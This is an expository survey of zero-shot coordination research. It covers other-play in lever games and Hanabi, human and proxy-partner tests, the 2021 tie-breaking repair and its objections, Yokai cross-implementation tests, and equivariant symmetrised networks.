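Experiments with language models suggest that labels can be an unreliable guide even when both agents can read them. Hayler and colleagues renamed the two signals in their cat-and-dog game from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", and separately translated the whole description into German. The rewards stayed the same, but the models' behaviour changed. With the coloured lights, for example, OpenAI's GPT models chose the safe option of removing the wall more often, while two smaller models that had nearly always chosen it did so less often. In another game, agents could coordinate either on the meaning of a label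 or on the structure of the task. Models that wrote their policies as computer code did not choose consistently between the two, so the labels added another way for coordination to fail.

Finally, the equilibrium claim assumes that the best policy under the other-play objective is unique, or at least that all the best policies are compatible with each other. If the reward for the odd lever were exactly 1/9, pulling it would have the same expected reward as choosing at random among the other nine, and two agents that broke this tie differently would never pull the same lever. Hu and colleagues did not state this assumption, and Treutlein and colleagues proved in 2021 that it can fail.

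## The first tests of other-play, in Hanabi with agents and with people

The lever game involves a single choice, so Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a long cooperative card game with hidden information in which players communicate mainly through a limited number of hints. Programs that play only with their training partners do very well at Hanabi. Ataraxos, the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), averages 24.45 of 25 points in the two-player game, and 24.65 if both players also search ahead during play. But in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which established the game as a test for AI, learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired.

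### The rules and the colour symmetries

The team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. The deck has 50 cards: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5 in each colour. In the two-player game each player holds five cards, and sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

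- give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand, at the cost of one of the team's eight hint tokens;
- discard a card, which wins back a token;
- play a card, which succeeds if it is the next one its colour needs and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team completes all the stacks, runs out of cards or loses its third life. AI researchers usually give a team that loses all its lives a score of zero, but some let it keep its points, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

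Hints are too scarce for players to learn every card's colour and rank, so good teams give hints additional meanings. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who learns that a card is green. If the partners have agreed to reveal a card's colour only when the card is playable, the player also learns that they can play it.

The rules are the same for all five colours. Swapping blue and red throughout the cards, stacks and hints does not change the game, and neither does any other of the 5! = 120 reorderings of the colours. The ranks are not interchangeable, because every stack must start with a 1 and the deck contains more 1s than 5s.

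In other-play training, a blue card may therefore look red to one player and green to the other. Suppose the agents try a convention where a red hint means "play your newest card" and a blue hint means "discard your oldest". The player giving the hint cannot tell which colour the partner will see, so the convention earns little reward and the agents become less likely to use it.

### Cross-play between trained agents

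Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They compared four methods, training agents with and without other-play, and each of those with and without an auxiliary task. In the auxiliary task, the agent also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or neither, as far as it can tell. To make the agents more varied, they used four network shapes, with one or two ordinary layers before the two memory layers, and with or without a connection that bypassed the memory. Three seeds for each shape gave 12 agents per method. Every pair of agents trained by the same method then played 10,000 games in each seating order.

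| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points with practically no drop in self-play scores. Agents in the lever game had to give up a tenth of their reward to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, but Hanabi evidently has strategies that score about 24 without depending on particular colours.

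The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play more than other-play alone, although it makes no use of symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to rely on what they know about their cards. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised cross-play by a further 4.4 points, but much of this gain is due to one very weak agent among those trained with the auxiliary task alone. The last two columns of the table imply that this agent averaged only about half a point with the other eleven, while the worst agent trained with both methods averaged about 20. Without these two agents, the gain is 1.4 points. Twelve training runs are too few to estimate how often such an outlier occurs, so it is unclear how much of the 4.4-point gain would recur if the experiment were repeated.

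### Conventions that survive the relabelling

Among the agents trained with other-play but no auxiliary task, the three with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with one another. With more complicated networks, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell. This is probably because a small network can learn only a few of the conventions that other-play permits, so separate runs tend to find the same one, while a larger network can learn more of them. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and each network shape had only three seeds.

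To find out what the agents' hints meant, Hu and colleagues recorded how often each action followed each hint in 1,000 games of self-play. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint to mean "play the second card". Other-play eliminated such conventions. The best agent trained with it used colour hints to tell its partner to save a card or, together with a later rank hint, to narrow down a card's identity. But its worst partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

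This second convention is as arbitrary as the SAD agents' code, but it breaks no colour symmetry. A partner who sees red where the other player sees blue still plays the fifth card, so the convention earns as much in other-play as in self-play. Other-play therefore gives agents no reason to abandon it, and they fail when they meet a partner for whom colour hints mean "save this card". (Treutlein and colleagues later explained the remaining gap in cross-play by ties between equally good policies.)

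*Off-Belief Learning* contains a clearer example of the same problem. Its other-play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner which card to play. An agent given an added reward for colour hints early in training learned to use colours instead. Other-play agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that relied on rank hints and only 4.05 with the one that relied on colour hints. Both conventions can treat the five colours alike, so the colour symmetries provide no way to choose between them.

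### The alternatives that failed

Before other-play, Hu and colleagues had tried three other methods in Hanabi, including k-level reasoning and a cognitive hierarchy. In a cognitive hierarchy, each new agent learns the best response to a mixture of all the earlier agents instead of only the previous one. They hoped that the first agent to learn would treat hints as plain facts, since its random partner means nothing by them, and that later agents would build on this in a similar way in every run.

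The cognitive hierarchy never exceeded 2.5 points in cross-play over five levels. It took several days to train, whereas SAD and other-play agents needed less than 20 hours to reach 23 points in self-play. The k-level agents improved unsteadily, averaging 6.87 in cross-play at the ninth level and 2.05 at the tenth. These failures may be partly due to how the agents were built, since the k-level agents in *Off-Belief Learning* reached 17.17 a year later.

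The third method trained a population of four agents by pairing them at random. Agents from two such populations averaged about 20 points together, although their settings differed less than those of the 12 agents in the main experiment. The two populations used colour hints in different ways, and both gave different colours different meanings. The agents still scored well together because they seldom used colour hints. Agents with incompatible conventions can therefore get a high cross-play score if they rarely rely on those conventions.

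### The test with twenty people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, and was told nothing about either. The other-play agent had the best cross-play score among those that also had the auxiliary task. The self-play agent was a published SAD model, also chosen by cross-play score. Because some decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

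| | With the other-play agent | With the self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games lost by running out of lives | 45% | 85% |

On the 20 matched decks, the other-play agent's team did better 15 times, did worse 3 times and tied twice. If the two agents were equally good, a result at least this favourable to other-play would happen about 4 times in 1,000.

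The difference between these two agents is thus unlikely to be luck, but the test is much weaker evidence of a difference between the two methods, because it included only one agent of each kind. The self-play agent also came from an earlier project with its own training set-up, so other-play may not account for the whole difference of 6.6 points. A fairer comparison would have used several agents from matched training runs, with and without other-play.

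The averages also depend on the scoring rule. Players kept their points when they ran out of lives, which Hu and colleagues considered more appropriate for a first meeting. Under the usual rule, 9 of the 20 games with the other-play agent would have scored zero, so its average could have been at most 13.75. The self-play agent's average could have been at most 3.75.

The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but less than half of that with people. An agent can therefore play well with other runs of the same program and still play poorly with people. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people, close to the 15 or so that earlier researchers had reported for hand-written programs designed to play with people.

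### Later tests with people

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), a study by Siu, Peña and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared an other-play agent supplied by its developers with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows fixed rules. The 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. One participant complained about the other-play agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference, although each had scored at least 20 points fewer in total with SmartBot.

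Experienced players rated the other-play agent lower than novices did. Siu and colleagues point out that other-play assumes a partner who also tries to avoid arbitrary conventions, but regular Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards. The study had no self-play agent, so it can't confirm or contradict the 2020 result.

The same group repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 241 people and eight agents, in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated other-play and SmartBot about equally as teammates, and gave some of the highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning. These agents choose their moves as if all earlier moves had come from a fixed policy. At the first level of training that policy is random, so the agent takes hints only at face value.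 At each later level it is the policy learned at the previous level, which lets conventions develop in a predictable order.

Of the eight agents, other-play scored highest on average with AI partners of other kinds, but these scores did not significantly predict people's ratings once the analysis excluded an agent that moved at random. Scores in cross-play with agents trained by the same method predicted the ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. Hu and colleagues had proposed cross-play as an easy way to judge whether a training method has potential with people, but it is a poor guide to people's opinion of a teammate.

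### Later tests with human proxies

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use human proxies, programs trained to imitate human players. *Off-Belief Learning* reports scores with a proxy trained on games from an online platform. With this proxy, SAD averaged 0.83 points, other-play 8.55, and off-belief learning between 13.56 and 16.76, depending on the level. Other-play's average was higher in the three-player game, at 12.18.

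The largest such test is the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 147,621 games from the website hanab.live and trained networks to predict the players' moves, as proxies for human players. Networks trained only by imitation lost all their lives in many games, which gives a score of zero, so the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. Other researchers can enter an agent for 1,000 games with the proxies but cannot download them, which prevents anyone from training against them.

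| Agent playing with the proxies | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (IPPO) | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Trained with an imitation of human play | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| The proxies with one another | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

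Other-play again did better than self-play, and with three players it also did better than an agent trained with an imitation of human play. But its mean score is about five points below its median, which suggests that a large minority of its games ended in zero while most of the others went well. If its nonzero scores averaged 20 points, for example, about 30% of its two-player games must have ended in zero.

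These results may understate what other-play can do. The challenge's other-play agent had a network without memory, while the 2020 agents had two memory layers and the off-belief agent was also recurrent. The challenge also did not include the later symmetry-based methods that improved on other-play's cross-play scores in Hanabi.

The main obstacle with these partners is probably that they follow conventions which treat all colours alike but which other-play agents do not share. Colour symmetry is a less likely cause, because Dizdarević and colleagues shuffled the colours at random when they trained the imitating networks, so the proxies had little opportunity to attach a special meaning to red or blue. The players on hanab.live use a published set of such conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared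 how often these players' cards failed with the failure rate expected if hints had only their literal meaning. Cards played immediately after a colour hint had pointed to them failed 41 percentage points less often than expected, compared with 20 points for rank hints. If colour hints carry more of the unstated meaning for these players, an agent that has learned to signal with ranks may misread colour hints.

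The proxies may lack some human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained their own imitation of human players on 1,700 games. It learned to play a new card after a colour hint, as people often do, but it did not learn a rarer skill. Skilled players sometimes hint one card to tell the partner to play another. When people played a card after a colour hint to a different one, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the hint's literal meaning predicts, while the imitation did no better than the prediction. The challenge's proxies learned from far more games and may have this skill, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them for it. The proxies also imitate players who have studied a common system, so an agent's score with them may differ from its score with the casual players of the 2020 test.

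## The 2021 proof that other-play is not optimal, and the tie-breaking repair

Hu and colleagues argued in 2020 that designers who cannot share labels can do no better than agree on other-play. A year later, Treutlein and colleagues formalized this argument as a mathematical problem and proved that other-play does not always solve it. Several incompatible policies can tie for the highest other-play value, and separate training runs may end at different ones. They also found a provably optimal repair, but rejected it as a general answer because it relies on an arbitrary agreement.

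### The label-free coordination game

The 2020 argument relied on an informal idea of a task without labels. Treutlein and colleagues replace that idea with a procedure, the label-free coordination game, in which each party sees the task with its own random labels. For a task D with two agents, the game runs as follows.

1. Each party receives its own copy of D, with the agents, states, actions and observations renumbered at random.
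2. Each party trains a joint policy on its copy, using a learning algorithm. A learning algorithm is any rule that takes a task and produces a probability distribution over joint policies, because different seeds may lead to different policies.
3. The game translates each joint policy back into the labels of D. If D has symmetries, there are several correct translations, and the game picks one at random.
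4. The first party contributes agent 1 from its joint policy, and the second party contributes agent 2 from its own. These two agents play one episode of D, and both parties receive the return.

If the parties use the algorithms σ₁ and σ₂, and π and ρ are their translated policies, each party's expected payoff is

U(σ₁, σ₂) = E J(π¹, ρ²).

The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm σ that maximizes U(σ, σ). Treutlein and colleagues also define the problem for a set of tasks, where one task is drawn at random, so the same algorithm has to handle any of them.

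The renumbering can make the same task look very different. Suppose two agents earn 1 for pulling levers with the same number and lose 1 otherwise. If the renumbering swaps the second agent's levers but not the first agent's, the party sees a game that rewards pulling levers with different numbers. Agents following an instruction such as "both pull lever 1" would now lose 1.

The random translation in the third step has the same effect as the random relabelling in other-play. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the parties' expected payoff is the same as if each had first applied the symmetriser, which averages a policy over the symmetries of the task. Two policies with the same symmetrised version are therefore interchangeable. In the game with nine equal levers and one odd one, for example, it doesn't matter whether a party trained its agents to pull lever 4 or lever 7. Other-play fails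 when it produces optimal policies that still differ after symmetrisation.

### Symmetries that swap the agents

To define the renumbered copies, Treutlein and colleagues use isomorphisms, which are relabellings that turn one task into another and preserve its dynamics and rewards. A symmetry is then an isomorphism from a task to itself. (Finding all the symmetries of a task is in general as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from their labels.)

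Unlike the 2020 definition, the 2021 definition lets a symmetry relabel each agent's actions differently and swap the agents. A convention such as "agent 1 goes first" therefore doesn't help interchangeable agents, because both may act as agent 1.

### The two-stage lever game

The counterexample to other-play is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, both agents pull a lever, and they earn 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. Before the second round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled. The game has four symmetries, because swapping the levers, the agents, both or neither leaves it unchanged.

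In the first round nothing distinguishes the levers, so under other-play each agent in effect picks one at random, and the pair earns 0 on average. After a mismatch, as in Crawford and Haller's repeated game, they can match at most half the time, so they again earn at most 0 on average. After a match, they can be certain of matching again and earning 1. Since they match in the first round half the time, the highest possible other-play value is ½ × 1 = 0.5.

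If agents could rely on their own numbering, as the 2020 definition allows, agent 1 could keep its lever after a mismatch while agent 2 switched, and the pair would earn 1 in total.

Two policies reach the maximum of 0.5. Under both, each agent tosses a coin to choose a lever in the first round and again after a mismatch. After a match, agents following the first policy repeat their choice, and agents following the second switch to the other lever. The table gives the average reward at each point for the three kinds of pair.

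| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 after a match | Round 2 after a mismatch | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repeat | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both switch | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One repeats, one switches | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Relabelling the levers does not turn the "repeat" policy into the "switch" policy, because neither depends on what the levers are called. Random relabelling during training therefore does not help separate runs learn the same policy.

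Suppose other-play learns "repeat" with probability p. Two separately trained agents follow the same rule with probability p² + (1 − p)² and different rules with probability 2p(1 − p), so they average

0.5 × (2p − 1)².

When p = 0.5, this is 0, no better than tossing coins throughout. Even if nine runs in ten learned "repeat", the average would be only 0.32.

The gap in the 2020 proof is its unstated assumption that two designers who maximise the other-play value arrive at compatible policies. In the two-stage lever game, each designer can find a policy with the maximum value of 0.5, yet the two policies can score −0.5 on average when paired. Treutlein and colleagues prove that any algorithm that sometimes learns "repeat" and sometimes "switch" in this game counts as an other-play algorithm but is not optimal in the label-free coordination problem.

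Other-play can still be an equilibrium here, though a poor one. If each party's agents repeat half the time and switch half the time, neither party can earn more than 0 by changing its algorithm alone. If the split is uneven, a party would gain by always choosing the more common rule.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind, rather than imperfect training, may have caused the gap between self-play and cross-play that remained in Hanabi with other-play. The agents that used colour hints in different ways fit this explanation, but nobody has shown that their policies were exactly tied.

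### Ten levers, and too many symmetries

The tie disappears if the two-stage game has ten levers instead of two. After a match, both agents can still repeat their choice, but if they both switch, they match only one time in nine, because nothing distinguishes the other nine levers. After a mismatch, their best option is to choose at random between the two levers they just pulled. Other-play therefore has only one optimal policy, apart from differences that the symmetriser removes, and Treutlein and colleagues regard it as a good solution.

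They use this version to compare other-play with Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection. That theory applies to games in standard form, which splits each player into separate decision-makers, one for each history the player might face. A symmetry of such a game can relabel the actions after one history without relabelling them after another. In the ten-lever game, it can shuffle the second-round levers without shuffling the first-round levers, because the second-round rewards do not depend on what happened in the first round.

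A solution that stays the same under all these symmetries must choose at random among all ten levers in both rounds. In the second round, the players can no longer identify a lever that produced a match, so they cannot repeat it. They match one time in ten and earn −0.8 per round on average, or −1.6 in total. The other-play policy also earns −0.8 in the first round, but in the second it earns 1 after a match and 0 on average after a mismatch, for a total of −0.7.

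The same format would prevent players from learning to communicate, because no player can work out from experience what the other's messages mean if message labels can change from one moment to the next. The comparison is informal, however, and depends on one way of translating a Dec-POMDP into Harsanyi and Selten's format.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that this format allows too many symmetries for the ten-lever game, while other-play allows too few for the two-lever game. They leave open whether some intermediate notion of symmetry would let agents coordinate as well as possible without tie-breaking.

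### Choosing among tied policies

The repair is other-play with tie-breaking. The parties agree in advance on a function that assigns a number to every joint policy. Each party then chooses the policy with the highest number among those that maximise the other-play value. The function must give equivalent policies the same number, even in differently labelled copies of the task, and only one group of equivalent policies may have the highest number. In the two-stage lever game, for example, the function could measure how strongly an agent's second action correlates with its first, which would favour "repeat".

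Treutlein and colleagues use a random hash function because it works for any task. A hash function turns a piece of data into a number that serves as its fingerprint. Here the hash function is an untrained neural network with random weights. All parties generate the weights from the same seed, so they have the same network. Each party then proceeds as follows.

1. It trains K joint policies with other-play, using different seeds.
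2. It plays many episodes with each joint policy, relabelling the agents independently by random symmetries.
3. It rewrites each episode without the original labels. The first lever an agent pulls becomes 0, the next new lever becomes 1, and a lever that comes up again keeps its number. A player who repeats thus produces the sequence 0, 0, and one who switches produces 0, 1, whatever the levers were called.
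4. It feeds the rewritten episodes to the hash network, with the agents in every possible order, and averages the results. This gives the policy's tie-breaking value.
5. It keeps the policy with the highest value.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free coordination problem, and that the parties are in equilibrium when they all use it. Its expected payoff equals the highest other-play value, which is 0.5 in the two-stage lever game. The 2020 argument was right about the highest payoff a shared algorithm can achieve, but other-play alone does not guarantee that payoff. The theorem assumes a tie-breaking function that always finds the top-ranked policy. With a finite K, a party may never train that policy, and it estimates the hash values from sampled episodes.

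The restriction to a shared algorithm matters because a pair would earn 1 if one party's agents always kept their lever after a mismatch and the other party's always switched. But the parties would first have to agree on who uses which algorithm, and the problem is to find one algorithm to recommend to everyone.

### The experiments

Treutlein and colleagues tested the repair in two small games, the two-stage lever game and the asymmetric lever game. The asymmetric game has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the agents earn 1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and −1 otherwise. In the third round, they earn 1 if agent 1 pulls lever 3, whatever agent 2 does, and 0 otherwise. The third round makes the agents distinguishable, so they can follow different rules after a mismatch.

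The highest other-play value in the asymmetric game is 2. The agents average 0 in the first round, always match in the second and earn 1 in the third. But they can do this in four ways, because after a match they may both repeat or both switch levers, and after a mismatch only agent 1 or only agent 2 may switch. Two agents earn 1 on average if their strategies differ on one of these choices, and 0 if they differ on both.

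For each game, the researchers trained 320 joint policies and divided them into ten sets of 32. Each set represented one party, which could choose among its first K policies. The agents had recurrent networks, which can remember earlier rounds, and received a bonus for keeping their choices random. The bonus helped them explore and encouraged them to choose uniformly wherever their choice made no difference to the return, which reduced the number of distinct policies the hash had to rank.

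Nearly all the policies came close to the highest other-play value, so poor training cannot explain the failures in cross-play. In the two-stage game, 163 of the 320 policies followed one rule and 157 followed the other. In the asymmetric game, 44% of the runs produced the policy in which both agents repeat after a match and agent 2 changes levers after a mismatch. The other three policies accounted for 21%, 19% and 16%.

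The researchers repeated the selection with 20 different hash networks. The table gives the average cross-play scores. The middle column gives the score the formula above predicts for the two-stage game if "repeat" and "switch" are equally common. In that case, a party lacks the policy that the hash favours only if all K of its policies follow the other rule, which has probability 1/2ᴷ.

| Policies to choose from (K) | Two-stage game, measured | Two-stage game, predicted | Asymmetric game, measured |
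|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | −0.03 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

With only ten parties, the difference between 0.48 and 0.38 could be due to chance. The asymmetric game needs more policies because the hash may favour a rare policy. A policy that appears in 16% of runs is missing from a set of eight about a quarter of the time.

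Tie-breaking requires each party to train K policies to obtain one. This was feasible here, since training for both games took about three days on a 2017 laptop. A harder task with many tied policies would require a larger K. Policies trained on a large task also seldom reach exactly the same value, so a party would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

### The objection to the repair

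Treutlein and colleagues do not recommend their tie-breaking method as a general solution. Zero-shot coordination is meant to prevent arbitrary agreements, and a shared random hash is one. Requiring a method to work on tasks not yet known does not rule out the hash, because parties can apply it to any task.

Treutlein and colleagues consider "repeat" the more reasonable policy in the two-stage game, but only 4 of the 20 hash networks favoured it. The repair also depends entirely on the parties sharing a seed. If each party drew its own hash network and 80% of networks favoured "switch", the formula would give an average of 0.5 × (0.6)² = 0.18, well below the 0.5 that parties with the same network earn.

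The parties could agree on a natural tie-breaking rule instead of a random one, such as a preference for simpler behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues accept that this could justify "repeat". But Goyal and Janssen's objection to Crawford and Haller applies here too, because the parties would need a further convention about which behaviour counts as natural.

The asymmetric game poses a further problem because every policy that is optimal under other-play contains an arbitrary choice. After a mismatch, one agent must change levers and the other must not, and Treutlein and colleagues see no good reason for choosing either. They would prefer agents that toss coins after a mismatch. If such agents also repeated after a match, they would earn 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Other-play agents earn about 1 on average when the four conventions are equally common, but 2 with tie-breaking. The coin-tossing policy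 is therefore not among the tied optimal policies, so no tie-breaking rule can select it, and an algorithm that is optimal in the label-free coordination problem can never learn it.

This argument depends on the choice of agent being arbitrary. The agents have different roles, so someone could propose that the agent with the extra task should always keep its lever. About 60% of the training runs ended with agent 2 changing levers, and Treutlein and colleagues note that a party could break ties by choosing the policy that its runs produce most often. But that rule would fail in the two-stage game, where the runs split almost evenly, and a different training program might most often produce a different policy.

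The 2021 paper concludes that the label-free coordination problem does not capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, and it proposes another setting. The parties may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but may not share seeds, parameters or code. Each party writes its own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task. These rules prevent the parties from using a common hash network. The new setting is less precise than the earlier problem, because nobody has defined where a high-level idea ends and an implementation detail begins. For example, "prefer the simpler policy" sounds like an idea, but a formula for measuring simplicity may be a detail. Without a formal definition, researchers cannot prove an algorithm optimal in the new setting and have to rely on experiments.

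### A test with different versions of the program

Researchers hardly tested this proposal for five years. Wolski and colleagues came closest to testing it in August 2026, when they compared different versions of an other-play program in an environment based on the cooperative card game Yokai.

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) introduced a card game environment as a harder test than Hanabi. Its smallest version has nine face-down cards in three colours, and the players must move them until the cards of each colour are connected. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint card shows one or more colours, and the player puts it on a card to suggest that card's colour. The hint may be ambiguous or false, and the card beneath it can no longer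 move.

A player may also end the game at the start of a turn. If the cards are correctly grouped, each hint card still face down earns 5 points and each one face up but not yet placed earns 2. Otherwise, the team earns nothing or loses a few points. Two players who use all four hints correctly and never stop early earn only 4 points, so a good score requires them to judge when both know enough to stop.

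Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran other-play with the symmetries that reorder the colours and those that rotate the grid by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They trained 12 seeds of each method on the two-player version with nine cards, and let the agents see the colours of cards they had already looked at. Agents trained with IPPO alone averaged 7.5 points in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play average to 4.8, which was still 1.8 points below its self-play average of 6.6.

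Wolski and colleagues call their test cross-implementation cross-play. To make their 22 versions, they varied details including the type of neural network, the size of the bonus for random choices, the initial weights, the number of layers, the discount factor and several settings that limit how far a single update can change the agent.

They discarded the eleven versions that averaged less than 5 points in self-play and kept the eleven that averaged at least 5. The test is still fair, because a party can measure its own agents' self-play score without contacting anyone. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within versions (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between versions (95% confidence interval 4.75 to 4.94).

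Differences in these details thus added little or nothing to what agents already lose when they are paired with a partner from another seed. The intervals allow a difference of perhaps 0.3 points, which is small compared with the 1.8-point gap that Ruhdorfer and colleagues found between self-play and cross-play.

But the comparison cannot show whether other-play resolves ties. Suppose eleven parties wrote different programs for the two-stage lever game, and each program learned "repeat" in half its runs and "switch" in the other half. Agents would average 0 whether their partners came from the same program or another, so the test would show no difference between programs even though coordination had failed. Wolski and colleagues observed that cross-play scores in Yokai tend to form several clusters. Agents that had learned a few incompatible conventions would produce this pattern, but differences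 in skill could also produce it.

The test covered only one game and one base algorithm, and one team made all the versions by changing settings in a common design. The team did not vary the list of symmetries. Separate teams would each have to draw up that list, and in Yokai they might well disagree, because cards move around the grid and Ruhdorfer and colleagues consider it impractical to list every symmetry.

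## Equivariant networks in 2022: building the symmetries into the policy

In other-play, agents learn the symmetries of a task from the episodes they train on. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), Muglich and colleagues build the symmetries into the policy instead. Their method, the equivariant coordinator, runs a neural network on relabelled versions of what the agent has seen and averages the results.

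Muglich and colleagues criticize other-play for three reasons. It does not guarantee an equivariant policy, as the game with ten equal levers showed. The network must also learn the symmetries from relabelled examples, and it may learn them imperfectly. Finally, other-play works only during training, so it cannot improve an already trained agent.

### The symmetriser

The averaging operation comes from research on single agents. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues studied tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the correct reaction to a pole tipping right mirrors the reaction to one tipping left. They made each layer of a network equivariant by averaging its weights over the relabellings, and the networks learned faster than ordinary ones. Muglich and colleagues apply the average to a whole network and use it to improve coordination.

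For a policy π and a symmetry group G with |G| members, the symmetriser is

S(π)(a | τ) = (1/|G|) Σ π(g(a) | g(τ)),

where the sum runs over every relabelling g in G. To calculate the new probability of action a after history τ, the program relabels the history in each of the |G| ways and runs the network on each version. Each time it reads off the probability of the action that corresponds to a, and then it averages these probabilities.

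Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which has a lit lamp above it. Swapping left and right for both the lamps and the doors leaves the task unchanged, so G contains the identity and the swap. The network has learned to favour the lit door, but is also biased towards the left.

| Position of the lit lamp | Original policy: left door | Original policy: right door | Symmetrised: left door | Symmetrised: right door |
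|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The original agent chooses the lit door with probability 0.9 when it is on the left and 0.6 when it is on the right. The symmetrised agent chooses it with the average of the two, 0.75, on either side, so it still prefers the lit door but no longer favours the left.

### Why the result is equivariant

To prove that the output is always equivariant, take any relabelling h in G and apply it to both the action and the history:

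S(π)(h(a) | h(τ)) = (1/|G|) Σ π(gh(a) | gh(τ)),

where gh means h followed by g. As g runs through the group, gh also runs through the group and reaches each member exactly once. The sum therefore has the same terms as before in a different order, and S(π)(h(a) | h(τ)) = S(π)(a | τ), which is the definition of equivariance.

This argument fails if the relabellings do not form a group. For example, three interchangeable levers can be relabelled by the rotation r, which sends lever 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The identity and r alone are not a group, because applying r twice gives a relabelling outside the set. If an agent always pulls lever 1, averaging over these two relabellings gives levers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so the agent still treats lever 2 differently from the others. Adding the double rotation completes the group, and averaging then gives each lever a probability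 of 1/3.

If π is already equivariant, every term in the sum equals π(a | τ), so the symmetriser leaves the policy unchanged. Training a network inside the symmetriser therefore searches all and only the equivariant policies that the network can represent.

The 2021 symmetriser of Treutlein and colleagues keeps one relabelling for a whole episode, whereas the 2022 symmetriser averages at every step. Suppose two players have learned to pull lever 4 twice in a game with nine equal levers, and earn a reward of 1 only if they match both times. They succeed with probability 1/9 under the 2021 symmetriser but only 1/81 under the 2022 one, because there each player picks at random again in each round. So an agent symmetrised the 2022 way can earn less than the other-play value of the policy it came from.

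### Relabelled versions of a policy become the same policy

Suppose two training runs end with a policy π and a relabelled version φ(π), where φ is in G. With the notation of Benintendi and colleagues, φ(π)(a | τ) = π(φ⁻¹(a) | φ⁻¹(τ)), where φ⁻¹ undoes φ. Symmetrising the relabelled policy gives

S(φ(π))(a | τ) = (1/|G|) Σ π(φ⁻¹g(a) | φ⁻¹g(τ)) = S(π)(a | τ),

because φ⁻¹g also runs through the whole group. The two agents now follow the same joint policy, so their cross-play score is simply its self-play score.

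Muglich and colleagues misplaced an inverse in the definition of a relabelled policy when they first published this result. The error does not matter for a swap, which is its own inverse, but with that definition the result fails for longer cycles, such as a rotation of five colours. A later version of the paper corrects the definition and omits the result, but the derivation above shows that the result holds under the corrected definition.

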